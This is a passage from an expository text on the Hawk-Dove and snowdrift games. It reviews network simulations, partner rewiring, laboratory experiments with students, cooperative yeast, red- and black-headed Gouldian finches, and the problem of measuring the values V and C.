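Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, compared scale-free networks with a lattice on which every player has four neighbours. When players added up their payoffs, scale-free networks raised cooperation in every type of social dilemma. When players averaged them, the gain was much smaller, and for some payoff values cooperation was lower than on the lattice. Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, started with only defectors and let cooperators arise by mutation.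 Cooperation was again much higher with summed payoffs than with averaged ones. As the average number of links rose, cooperation fell with summed payoffs and rose with averaged ones, so the difference shrank.

Neither summing nor averaging payoffs is obviously right. Summing assumes that a hub has time to play all its neighbours, while averaging assumes that it has no more contests than anyone else. Maciejewski and colleagues object that averaging makes players in different positions play different games. When a hub with 50 links meets a player with one, the payoff counts in full for that player but is divided by 50 for the hub. They therefore consider summed payoffs the only meaningful basis for comparing networks.

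An intermediate assumption is that every player starts one contest per round with a random neighbour. If players have four links on average, a hub with 50 links then has about 13.5 contests per round, and a player with four links has two. The hub has 12.5 times as many links but nearly seven times as many contests.

### The copying rule without hubs

The early reply to Santos and Pacheco found that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the benefit of scale-free networks depends strongly on how players update. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez studied such dependence systematically in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008), using networks on which everyone has the same number of links. They simulated the whole range of two-player games on lattices with four, six and eight neighbours, on random networks and on small-world networks. In the snowdrift game they found that

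- copying by payoff difference lowered the share of Doves, and did so most on lattices with six or eight neighbours,
- copying in proportion to payoff made the network matter much less,
- copying the best neighbour clearly raised the share of Doves on lattices with six or eight neighbours.

Lattices with four neighbours gave much the same results as random networks with four links per player. These lattices contain no triangles, so no two of a player's neighbours are linked to each other. On lattices with six or eight neighbours, about 40% of such pairs are linked. The researchers concluded that a lattice affects cooperation differently from a random network only if it has many triangles. Replacing a few links with long-distance ones made almost no difference.

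Roca and colleagues also questioned the explanation that Doves fail on lattices because they form branches instead of compact clusters. Nowak and May's 1992 game, in which cooperators did well, lies almost on the boundary between the Prisoner's Dilemma and the snowdrift game. The payoffs change smoothly across this boundary, so a sudden reversal there would be surprising. Nowak and May's players copied their best neighbour, unlike Hauert and Doebeli's. When Roca and colleagues used the same update rule on both sides of the boundary, they found no reversal.

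The Stag Hunt was the only game in which lattices with many triangles raised cooperation under every rule. In this game, each player does best by matching the other's choice to cooperate or defect.

### Moving links away from Hawks

People and many animals can stop dealing with an aggressive partner. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) simulated this with 1,000 players who had 30 links each. Every player earns more from a Dove than from a Hawk, so in a linked Hawk-Dove pair, the Dove wants to move the link to someone else and the Hawk wants to keep it.

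The player with the higher total payoff is only slightly more likely to win the dispute. In the running example, a Dove with 30 Hawk neighbours wins about 47% of its disputes with a Hawk that has 30 Dove neighbours. A Dove that wins moves the link to one of the Hawk's other neighbours, chosen at random.

The outcome depends on how fast players rewire their links compared with how fast they change strategy. Without rewiring, the results matched those for players who meet at random. When rewiring was about four times as fast as strategy change, Doves eliminated Hawks across the full range of snowdrift payoffs, and cooperators won even in the hardest Prisoner's Dilemma tested. Players with more links had to rewire faster for cooperators to win that Prisoner's Dilemma.

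Tomassini and colleagues built a more detailed model in 2009. They used the corrected payoffs. Their 1,000 players began with about ten links each, placed at random, and half were Doves. Each player assigns a trust weight between 0 and 1 to each partner, starting at 0.5. The model repeatedly picks a random player and does the following:

1. With probability 1 − q, the player reconsiders its strategy, copying a random neighbour with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff if that neighbour earned more.
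2. With probability q, it considers dropping a partner instead. It goes ahead with probability 1 − s, where s is its average trust in its partners.
3. If it goes ahead, it chooses a partner, most likely one it trusts little. The partner may refuse, with a probability equal to the average of their trust in each other. (The published formula gives one minus this average, which contradicts the explanation that links are harder to cut when the partner values them.)
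4. If the link breaks, a neighbour that the player trusts introduces it to someone whom that neighbour trusts. If the two are already linked, the search goes one step further, and if that fails too, the player links to someone at random.
5. The player and its partners update their trust in each other.

In step 5, a player takes the difference between its payoff and what it would have earned if the partner had played the other strategy, then divides that difference by D times its number of links. For players with ten links in the running example, trust changes as follows.

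| Player | Partner | Change in the player's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | Dove | +0.025 |
| Dove | Hawk | −0.025 |
| Hawk | Dove | +0.1 |
| Hawk | Hawk | −0.1 |

All players gain trust in Doves and lose trust in Hawks. A Dove takes 20 updates to lose all trust in a Hawk, while a Hawk takes only five to trust a Dove completely.

With the payoffs of the running example, two thirds of the population should be Doves if players meet at random, but in the simulations everyone became a Dove. The same happened for almost all payoffs in the Hawk-Dove range, even at q = 0.2, the lowest value shown. Doves could take over when they started as 1% of the population, except at the payoffs least favorable to them. Results were similar in networks of 3,000 and 10,000 players.

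### How leaving cuts off a Hawk's victims

Under random meeting, a Hawk keeps finding Doves at the same rate, no matter how it treated the last one.

In the 2009 model, a Dove that has lost all trust in its Hawk partners and fully trusts its Dove partners tries to drop only Hawks. The Hawk trusts the Dove completely, so it refuses half of the time, but the Dove can try again. Once the link breaks, the Dove finds a new partner through a trusted neighbour. The new partner is usually another Dove, so a link that benefited the Hawk is usually replaced by one between two Doves.

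Hawks can also look for new Doves to exploit. Two Hawks that distrust each other always agree to part, and a Hawk's Dove neighbours may introduce it to other Doves. But each new victim also loses trust and leaves. As Hawks lose links, their total payoffs fall. In the running example, with the corrected payoffs, a Dove with ten Dove neighbours earns 3.3. To earn more, a Hawk must have at least six more Dove neighbours than Hawk neighbours. Hawks that cannot maintain this margin copy the Doves around them.

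This produces assortment by choice, whereas in the earlier formulas it came from kinship or from offspring staying close to their parents. The evolved networks had about 11 links per player, many more triangles than a random network, and a few hubs with unusually many links. Doves formed tight groups around a well-connected Dove.

Tomassini and colleagues tested the stability of these populations by simultaneously switching the best-connected 30% of Doves to Hawk. At T = 1.6 and S = 0.4, where random meeting would give 60% Hawks, every run returned to full cooperation. At T = 1.9 and S = 0.1, where it would give 90% Hawks, the share of Doves fell below 10%. The population still recovered at q = 0.5 and q = 0.8, but at q = 0.2 half of the runs ended with only Hawks, because players changed strategy faster than Doves could leave. Conversely, switching the best-connected Hawks to Dove at the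 same payoffs could turn an all-Hawk population into one of Doves, so the outcome at these payoffs depends on the population's history.

The trust weights are a kind of memory, which the standard game excludes. Players use these weights only to choose partners, never to decide how to play. The model also makes new partners easy to find. An animal that must give up its territory to escape an aggressive neighbour loses much more by leaving than the model's players do, so the result applies better to human acquaintances than to territorial animals.

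### Contests that change with behaviour

The game may also change, for example if cooperation improves a shared resource. In *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept the links fixed but let the benefit in the snowdrift game depend on the last encounter. If both neighbours cooperated, their next game has benefit b₁; otherwise it has a lower benefit, b₂. They assumed weak selection, averaged payoffs and death-birth updating, and asked how large b₁ must be for a single cooperator to be more likely to take over than it would be by chance alone.

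Rewarding mutual cooperation lowered the benefit required for cooperation in the donation game, the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator pays c to give its partner b, but raised it in the snowdrift game. On a network of many linked pairs that all share one hub, with b₁ − b₂ = c, the required benefit fell from 8.0c to 5.6c in the donation game and rose from 1.13c to 1.52c in the snowdrift game. It changed in the same directions in calculations for real networks, including those of grooming macaques, beetles and the members of a karate club.

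The reason is easiest to see in a large population in which everyone is linked to everyone. A single cooperator beats luck there if R + 2S > T + 2P. The payoff S counts twice because cooperators mostly meet defectors while they are rare. Here R = b₁ − c/2, S = b₂ − c, T = b₂ and P = 0, so the condition becomes

b₁ + b₂ > 5c/2.

Lowering b₂ reduces the payoffs of a lone cooperator and the defector that exploits it by the same amount, but the cooperator's loss counts twice. In the donation game, a lone cooperator receives no benefit, so lowering the benefit reduces only the defector's payoff.

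"Harder" here means harder than if everyone always played the richer game. The reward does help compared with always playing the poorer one. A drop of c is also large. With b₁ = 1.52c, the poorer game has b₂ = 0.52c, so a player who clears the road alone loses more than they gain, and the game is no longer a snowdrift game.

Zhang and colleagues' threshold concerns which type eventually takes over. The effect on a lasting mixture can be different. Under random meeting, their payoffs give a Hawk share of

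(b₂ − b₁ + c/2)/(2b₂ − b₁ − c/2).

With b₁ = 4 and c = 2, as in the running example, lowering b₂ from 4 to 3.5 reduces the share of Hawks from 33% to 25%. With b₁ = 2.5 and the same c, lowering b₂ from 2.5 to 2.3 raises the share of Hawks from 67% to 73%. For small changes, the effect reverses at b₁ = 3c/2, or V/C = 1/2, so making the game less valuable after a failure to cooperate reduces aggression only where Hawks are already the minority.

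## Tests in the laboratory, in yeast and in wild animals

To test the formula V/C, a researcher has to know V and C independently of how often individuals fight, and also who meets whom. Laboratory games between people meet both conditions because the experimenter sets the payoffs and the matching, but the payoffs are money and strategies change through learning instead of reproduction. In yeast and wild animals, the payoffs are offspring, as the theory requires, but they are much harder to know in advance.

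### Students in one population

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, ran eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10. They set V = 12 and C = 18 and added 3 to every payoff so that none was negative. The students chose between two actions labelled A and B and never saw the words "hawk" and "dove".

| | Opponent plays Hawk | Opponent plays Dove |
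|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0 | 15 |
| **Dove** | 3 | 9 |

The predicted share of Hawk play is 12/18, or two thirds. Each period lasted 120 seconds. The computer gave each student a random starting action, and the student could then switch at any moment while watching the payoffs change on the screen. In half of the periods, each student played against all the others at once and received the average payoff. Random pairing would give the same average in the long run, but with chance variation along the way, so this design comes very close to the theory's well-mixed population.

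Hawk play started near 50%, reached about two thirds within seconds and stayed there. The estimated share at the end of a period was 69%. Fighting also lowered the groups' earnings, about as much as the equilibrium predicts. Students would have earned 9 each if they had all played Dove, while the equilibrium average is 5, or 56% of that. By the end of a period, the groups were earning 55% of the all-Dove payoff.

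With only 12 players, the theory gives two slightly different predictions. Hawks and Doves earn the same when there are nine Hawks (75%), one more than V/C suggests, because nobody plays against themselves. Players who copied whoever earned more would therefore settle at nine. With eight Hawks (67%), however, no player gains by switching. A Dove then earns 4.6 and a Hawk 5.5, but a Dove that switched would become the ninth Hawk and earn only 4.1. The observed 69% is closer to eight Hawks than to nine, which fits students who worked out their own best action better than students who imitated the successful.

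At any moment only about 60% of the students were playing the action that paid more, and this share did not rise with practice. They had little reason to do better, since the two actions paid almost the same after the first few seconds. Many students played mostly Hawk or mostly Dove, so the group reached a Hawk proportion of V/C largely as a mixture of types.

The experiment used only one pair of values for V and C. It shows that people settle near playing Hawk two thirds of the time when V/C is two thirds, but not that their behaviour would follow V/C if the payoffs changed.

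### The same students in two populations

In the other half of the periods, the students were divided into two groups of six, and each student played only against the other group. The payoffs and the screen stayed the same, and the students did not know which matching was in use. Half of the sessions began with one population and half with two. Any difference between the treatments must therefore come from how the students were matched.

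In theory, one group should end up playing only Hawk and the other only Dove. The students clearly moved in this direction but did not fully separate.

| At the end of a period | One population, predicted | One population, observed | Two populations, predicted | Two populations, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk share overall | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Gap in Hawk share between the two groups | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
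| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |

(The predicted gap of 21 points in the single population is what chance alone produces between two arbitrary halves of the group.)

The one-sided equilibrium is strikingly unfair. A student in the Hawk group earns 15 and a student in the Dove group earns 3, so half of the students had good reason to resist, and some may have done so. At the start of the two-population periods, the average share of Hawk play across the two groups jumped to two thirds or more before declining. Oprea and colleagues interpret this as a possible vendetta that fades when it doesn't raise earnings.

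The starting point influenced which group ended up more hawkish. In some periods, the computer's random starting actions put one group above two thirds Hawk and the other below. When the group that started above two thirds had also been more hawkish at the end of the previous period, it finished more hawkish again in 17 of 19 periods. When the other group started above two thirds, the previously more hawkish group stayed ahead in only 9 of 20.

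Earlier experiments had given weaker support. In a 1996 study by Daniel Friedman, players made 10 to 16 simultaneous choices in a row. The group came within two players of the predicted mix in almost seven eighths of the one-population cases, but within one player in fewer than a third. With two populations, 81% of the cases stayed near the mixed equilibrium and only 14% came within one player of the one-sided outcome. Arigapudi and Heller derive a lasting mixture in two populations for people who judge each action by a few trials. Sixteen rounds may also have been too few for the groups to separate.

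### Groups that partly overlap

Members of most real groups have contests both with each other and with outsiders. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, gave each student a payoff that combined both kinds of contest. κ is the weight on contests with the other group, so at κ = 0 the two groups are separate well-mixed populations, and at κ = 1 students play only against outsiders.

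If one group happens to have extra Hawks, they make Hawk less profitable for everyone who faces them. When κ is below one half, they affect their own group more than the other, and the difference between the groups disappears. When κ is above one half, they affect the other group more, and the difference grows. Under the replicator equation, a small gap changes at the rate

(2κ − 1)V(C − V)/(2C),

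which reduces to the rates given earlier for one and two populations.

The payoffs were the same as in the 2011 experiment. The 144 students were split into six sessions, each with two groups of 12. Each session used six values of κ, in a different order, for 210 seconds each. The table compares the gap in Hawk share between the two groups over the last 60 seconds with the gap the theory predicts.

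| κ | Predicted Hawk shares | Predicted gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 67% and 67% | 0 | 0 to 13 points |
| 0.6 | 100% and 17% | 83 points | 31, 37 and 65 points in three sessions, about 15 in the others |
| 0.8 | 100% and 0% | 100 points | 45 points in one session, 70 to 95 in the others |
| 1 | 100% and 0% | 100 points | 93 points on average |

The result for κ = 0.4 matters most for the single-population formula. Both groups kept a mixture of Hawk and Dove, as the theory predicts, even with 40% of the weight on contests with outsiders.

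The theory did worst at κ = 0.6, where one group should play only Hawk while the other keeps a few Hawks. Part of the reason may be that some groups had too little time to separate, since by the formula above the gap grows only a fifth as fast as at κ = 1. In the sessions that did separate, it was usually the Dove side that fell short of the prediction. Benndorf and colleagues suggest that some of its members kept playing Hawk in the hope of forcing the other side to give way. In some sessions with κ = 0.8, which group played Hawk more often changed several times.

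### Why there were too few Hawks

The students played Hawk less than two thirds of the time wherever Benndorf and colleagues expected a mixture. They may have been cautious, since Hawk pays either 0 or 15 and Dove pays either 3 or 9, or they may have made errors. In *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk dove game*, Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017) showed that a model with noisy choices predicts both less Hawk play than in the equilibrium mixture and incomplete separation between groups, and they found both effects in their data.

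A small amount of noise in students' choices is enough to keep the share of Hawks below the prediction. Suppose that students choose the better action only 60% of the time when it earns 0.6 points more. At 60% Hawks, Hawk earns (12 − 18 × 0.6)/2 = 0.6 points more than Dove, so 60% of students choose Hawk and the share stays about seven points below the prediction. Mistakes pull the share towards one half, and near the equilibrium they reduce a student's payoff very little.

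An experiment with V/C below one half could separate the two explanations. Noise would then produce too many Hawks, while caution would still produce too few. The 2011 and 2016 experiments both used a ratio of two thirds, so they can't distinguish noise from caution.

Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) later tested a much wider range of coupled games, with 48 variants that included other kinds of two-player game. The results again largely agreed with the theory, with some systematic deviations.

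### Yeast that share their sugar

In yeast the payoff is growth, so a strategy with a higher payoff directly gains a larger share of the population. Baker's yeast can live on sucrose only after an enzyme, invertase, has split it into simpler sugars. The splitting happens outside the cell membrane, and according to Gore in *Games microbes play*, about 99% of the product drifts away before the cell can take it up. A cell that makes invertase therefore uses its own resources to feed mostly its neighbours. A mutant that makes none saves those resources and lives on the sugars the others produce.

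Gore, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that the mutants could invade a population of producers, and that producers could also invade a population of mutants over a wide range of conditions. The two coexisted in a culture that was physically well mixed. Their coexistence is the central prediction of the snowdrift game, with producers as cooperators.

The mixture came from more complicated payoffs than those in the Hawk-Dove table. Gore's model has nonlinear benefits. If extra sugar helps a hungry cell more than a well-fed one, the 1% a producer keeps is valuable when producers are rare and nearly worthless when they are common. If growth rose in proportion to sugar, a producer would always gain the same amount from that 1%, and one type would always win, depending on whether the gain covered the cost.

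An illustrative example shows how this sets a mixture. Suppose that growth is the square root of the sugar a cell gets, and that a population of only producers supplies one unit per cell. A lone producer among mutants has 0.01 units and grows by 0.1 before costs, while the mutants have none. If making the enzyme costs 0.01, producers and mutants grow equally fast when about 25% of the cells are producers. If it costs 0.02, they do so at about 6%. The producers' share depends on the cost, as in the Hawk-Dove game, but it does not follow a rule as simple as V/C.

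Glucose switches off the invertase gene, so producers make the enzyme when sugar is scarce. A producer therefore makes it when living among mutants and stops when living among other producers. Gore considers this the optimal strategy for a snowdrift game. The strategy resembles Bully in the 1973 simulation, which also reached a stable mixture with a type that never changes its behaviour.

### Is the yeast game really Hawk-Dove?

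In the Hawk-Dove game, everyone would do better if nobody played Hawk. In *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) concluded from experiments and a mathematical model that yeast can be different, because a mixture of producers and non-producers can do better than producers alone.

The payoff order T > R > S > P allows for that. If a share x of the population defects, the average payoff is

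(1 − x)²R + x(1 − x)(T + S) + x²P.

When the fraction of defectors, x, is small, the average payoff is about R + x(T + S − 2R), so the first few defectors raise the average if T + S is greater than 2R. This never happens in the Hawk-Dove game, where T + S and 2R both equal V, or in the standard snowdrift game, where T + S also equals 2R. But with T = 5, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 0, the payoffs have the same order and a few defectors do raise the average. Coexistence in yeast is therefore good evidence for the frequency dependence in the theory, but not for its claim about waste.

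Yeast payoffs also depend on crowding. In *Kluyveromyces lactis*, another yeast, some cells form clusters that settle quickly, and single cells can attach to the clusters and settle with them without the burden of forming one. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes this as a snowdrift game whose payoffs change with the number of cells present. At high density, the single cells often meet clusters and exploit them well. At low density, they struggle to persist, even though they grow faster on their own. Payoffs measured at one density would therefore lead to the wrong predicted mixture at another. The value of a nest site in the models of Argasinski and Broom similarly depends on how full the habitat is.

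### Yeast and the lattice results

Gore also compared well-mixed yeast cultures with spatially structured ones. Spatial structure always helped cooperation in these experiments, whereas Hauert and Doebeli's lattice simulations had suggested that it often harms cooperation in the snowdrift game.

This counts against applying the 2004 result to microbes, though the simulations themselves may be correct. The harmful effect in the simulations depended on individuals copying each other according to payoff differences, and it almost vanished under death-birth updating. Yeast cells reproduce by dividing rather than by copying each other, and without stirring, the daughter cells stay close by.

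Spatial structure may also change the payoffs. In a stirred culture, sugar that leaves a producer feeds all cells equally, but in an unstirred one it passes the producer's neighbours first, and these are often its own descendants. A lattice changes only whom Hawks and Doves meet, while the structure of a yeast culture may also change who gets the sugar. The yeast result therefore supports the general point that spatial effects depend on how individuals replace each other, but it does not isolate which part of the spatial structure was responsible.

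### Red and black finches

The game is harder to find in wild animals, because few species have inherited types that correspond to Hawks and Doves. Kokko, Griffith and Pryke (2014), in *The hawk-dove game in a sexually reproducing species*, stated that nobody had documented such types in a real population, and proposed the Gouldian finch of northern Australia as the first example.

Most Gouldian finches have a red or black head, and a few have a yellow one. *Watch out! High vigilance at small waterholes when alone in open trees*, a field study, reports about 70% black and 30% red. Red-headed birds are more aggressive and dominate black-headed ones. According to Kokko and colleagues, red birds invade black populations, but when they become too common their fitness drops severely because they become worse parents.

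Experiments support the second half of this pattern. In *Frequency-dependent physiological trade-offs between competing colour morphs*, Pryke, Astheimer and colleagues changed the mix of colours around captive males and measured their hormones and immune function. Red males in competitive surroundings, particularly among many other reds, had strong stress responses and weakened immunity. In another experiment, Pryke and Griffith changed the competitive environment and the number of chicks in the nest to see how males of each colour divide their effort between aggression and parenting.

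A red male, the Hawk here, does poorly among many reds mainly because constant competition leaves him stressed and less able to raise his young, not because he is injured. The game requires only that a Hawk suffer more from meeting Hawks than a Dove does, so this still has the structure of a Hawk-Dove game, but counting wounds would not measure C.

Sexual reproduction adds complications that the original game leaves out. *Genetics and evidence for balancing selection of a sex-linked colour polymorphism* places the gene for head colour on the Z chromosome, with red dominant over black. Male birds have two Z chromosomes and females have one. If 20% of these chromosomes carried the red version and birds paired at random, 36% of males but only 20% of females would have red heads. Because one gene sets both shares, the two sexes generally can't both be at their own best mixture.

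Mixed pairs also do badly. When Pryke and Griffith made the same females breed with males of both colours, more than 30% of the offspring from mixed pairings died. Suppose that the loss is exactly 30%, that birds pair at random, and that one bird in ten is red. Nine out of ten red birds then have a black partner, so red birds lose 27% of their young on average, while black birds lose 3%. The loss is greater for whichever colour is rarer, which works against the advantage that a rare Hawk would otherwise have.

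If four fifths of the birds paired only with their own colour and the rest paired at random, the losses would shrink to 5.4% and 0.6%. This helps explain why, in the model of Kokko and colleagues, each colour can recover from rarity only if birds choose partners of their own colour often enough.

Assortment thus has opposite effects in contests and in mating. Hawks become rarer when they meet each other more often in contests, whereas red finches lose fewer young when they mate with each other, and so persist. Kokko and colleagues add that because red birds contribute less parental care, their persistence makes the whole population significantly smaller. The shared loss from aggression is then a loss of birds, which is serious for an endangered species.

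The experiments with different colour mixes are stronger evidence for the theory than the long coexistence of the two colours, because they show that a red male's condition depends on how many other reds are around. Chance should remove one colour from a small population even if neither has an advantage, so their coexistence suggests that selection maintains them, and the genetic study reports evidence of this. Coexistence alone doesn't confirm the theory, however, because selection can maintain two types for other reasons and the colours differ in more than aggression. The waterhole study reports that red birds venture into new places and try new foods more readily, while black birds are quicker to explore changes in familiar surroundings.

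### Spiders, flies and the use of cues

Many field studies test a different part of the theory, the prediction that animals settle contests by a visible difference between them. Maynard Smith described a particularly direct test with funnel-web spiders, which fight over webs. Early in a contest the spiders vibrate the web, which reveals any difference in weight, and the lighter one retreats. Gluing a small lead weight to the back of a spider that would have lost can make it win.

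The lead adds weight but no muscle, so the opponent must be responding to the cue rather than to strength. The experiment doesn't show whether giving way to a heavier spider is the best response, since that depends on how much a web is worth and how dangerous a fight would be. It also doesn't test the V/C prediction, which applies when no such cue exists.

The effect of ownership is harder to isolate. Maynard Smith had little doubt that prior occupancy settles contests without escalation, and thought that field workers had made great efforts to show that owners value the resource more. This is sometimes true, but he considered it usually irrelevant, because ownership would settle the contest even if both animals valued the resource equally. But when owners do have more to gain, their success can't show which explanation is right, so the best tests are those in which the same animals swap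 roles.

Maynard Smith's favourite example of mixed behaviour came from Geoff Parker, who later co-wrote the 1976 paper with him. After the 1973 article appeared, Maynard Smith learned that Parker had already shown that dung flies behave exactly as the theory predicted. The match is impressive because Parker had studied the flies before he knew of the theory, so nobody had chosen the example to fit it.

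### The trouble with V and C

The main criticism of the field evidence is that researchers rarely measure V and C in units of reproduction. Without these measurements, any share of Hawks between 0 and 1 can be matched by choosing suitable values of V and C. If 30% of finches are red, for example, one can always say that the prize must be worth 30% of the cost. Used this way, the formula describes the population, but no observed share of Hawks could contradict it.

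V and C are difficult to measure directly. To find V, an observer must follow the winner and the loser for a long time after the contest. C is even harder to measure, because animals avoid fights when fights are dangerous. With V = 2 and C = 60, only one contest in 900 becomes a fight, and a field worker may never see the kind of injury that deters the animals from fighting. If V and C are each uncertain by 20%, a predicted share of Hawks of 33% could be anywhere between 22% and 50%.

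Finding that two types coexist doesn't help much either. *Territorial-sneaker games with non-uniform interactions and female mate choice* applies a model similar to Hawk-Dove to *Mnais* damselflies, in which orange-winged males defend egg-laying sites and clear-winged males sneak matings. In the model, some encounters can be more frequent than others, and females can prefer one type. The model is a plausible explanation because it produces a lasting mixture under a broad range of conditions, but for the same reason the mixture alone is a weak test of it. Where two species share a habitat, the mixture breaks down, with *M. costalis* males becoming orange-winged and *M. pruinosa* males tending towards clear wings. This observation is more informative.

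Krivan and Cressman (2022) developed a version of the game in which all costs are time lost, and the time depends on the strategies involved. This eases the measurement problem, because an observer can record the length of a contest far more easily than its effect on lifetime reproduction. To predict what selection will do, though, one still has to know how lost time affects the number of offspring.

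The best reply to the criticism is that a researcher can estimate V and C by changing the share of Hawks, without observing any injuries. In the basic game, the Hawks' advantage over Doves is (V − Cx)/2, where x is the share of Hawks. This is a straight line that starts at V/2 and falls with slope C/2. Suppose an experimenter sets up one population with 10% Hawks and another with 90%, and Hawks leave 0.7 more offspring than Doves per contest in the first and 1.7 fewer in the second. The slope is then −3, so C = 6, and extending the line back to zero Hawks gives an advantage of 1, so V = 2. The predicted equilibrium share of Hawks is V/C, or one third, and this prediction uses no data from the wild population. A third test population, say with 50% Hawks, would show whether the line is straight.

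Researchers can test whether birds meet at random without knowing V or C. If 30% of the birds are red and they meet at random, 9% of contests should be between two red birds, 42% between a red and a black one and 49% between two black ones. If contests between birds of the same colour are more common than this, the plain formula doesn't apply and the version with assortment is needed.

Yeast researchers can mix strains in any proportion and count the cells after a few generations, so they can find the share at which the strains do equally well. In the finch experiments, researchers changed the proportion of red birds and found effects in the predicted direction. But they measured hormone levels and immune responses, not numbers of surviving young, so the results don't show the share at which red and black birds would do equally well.
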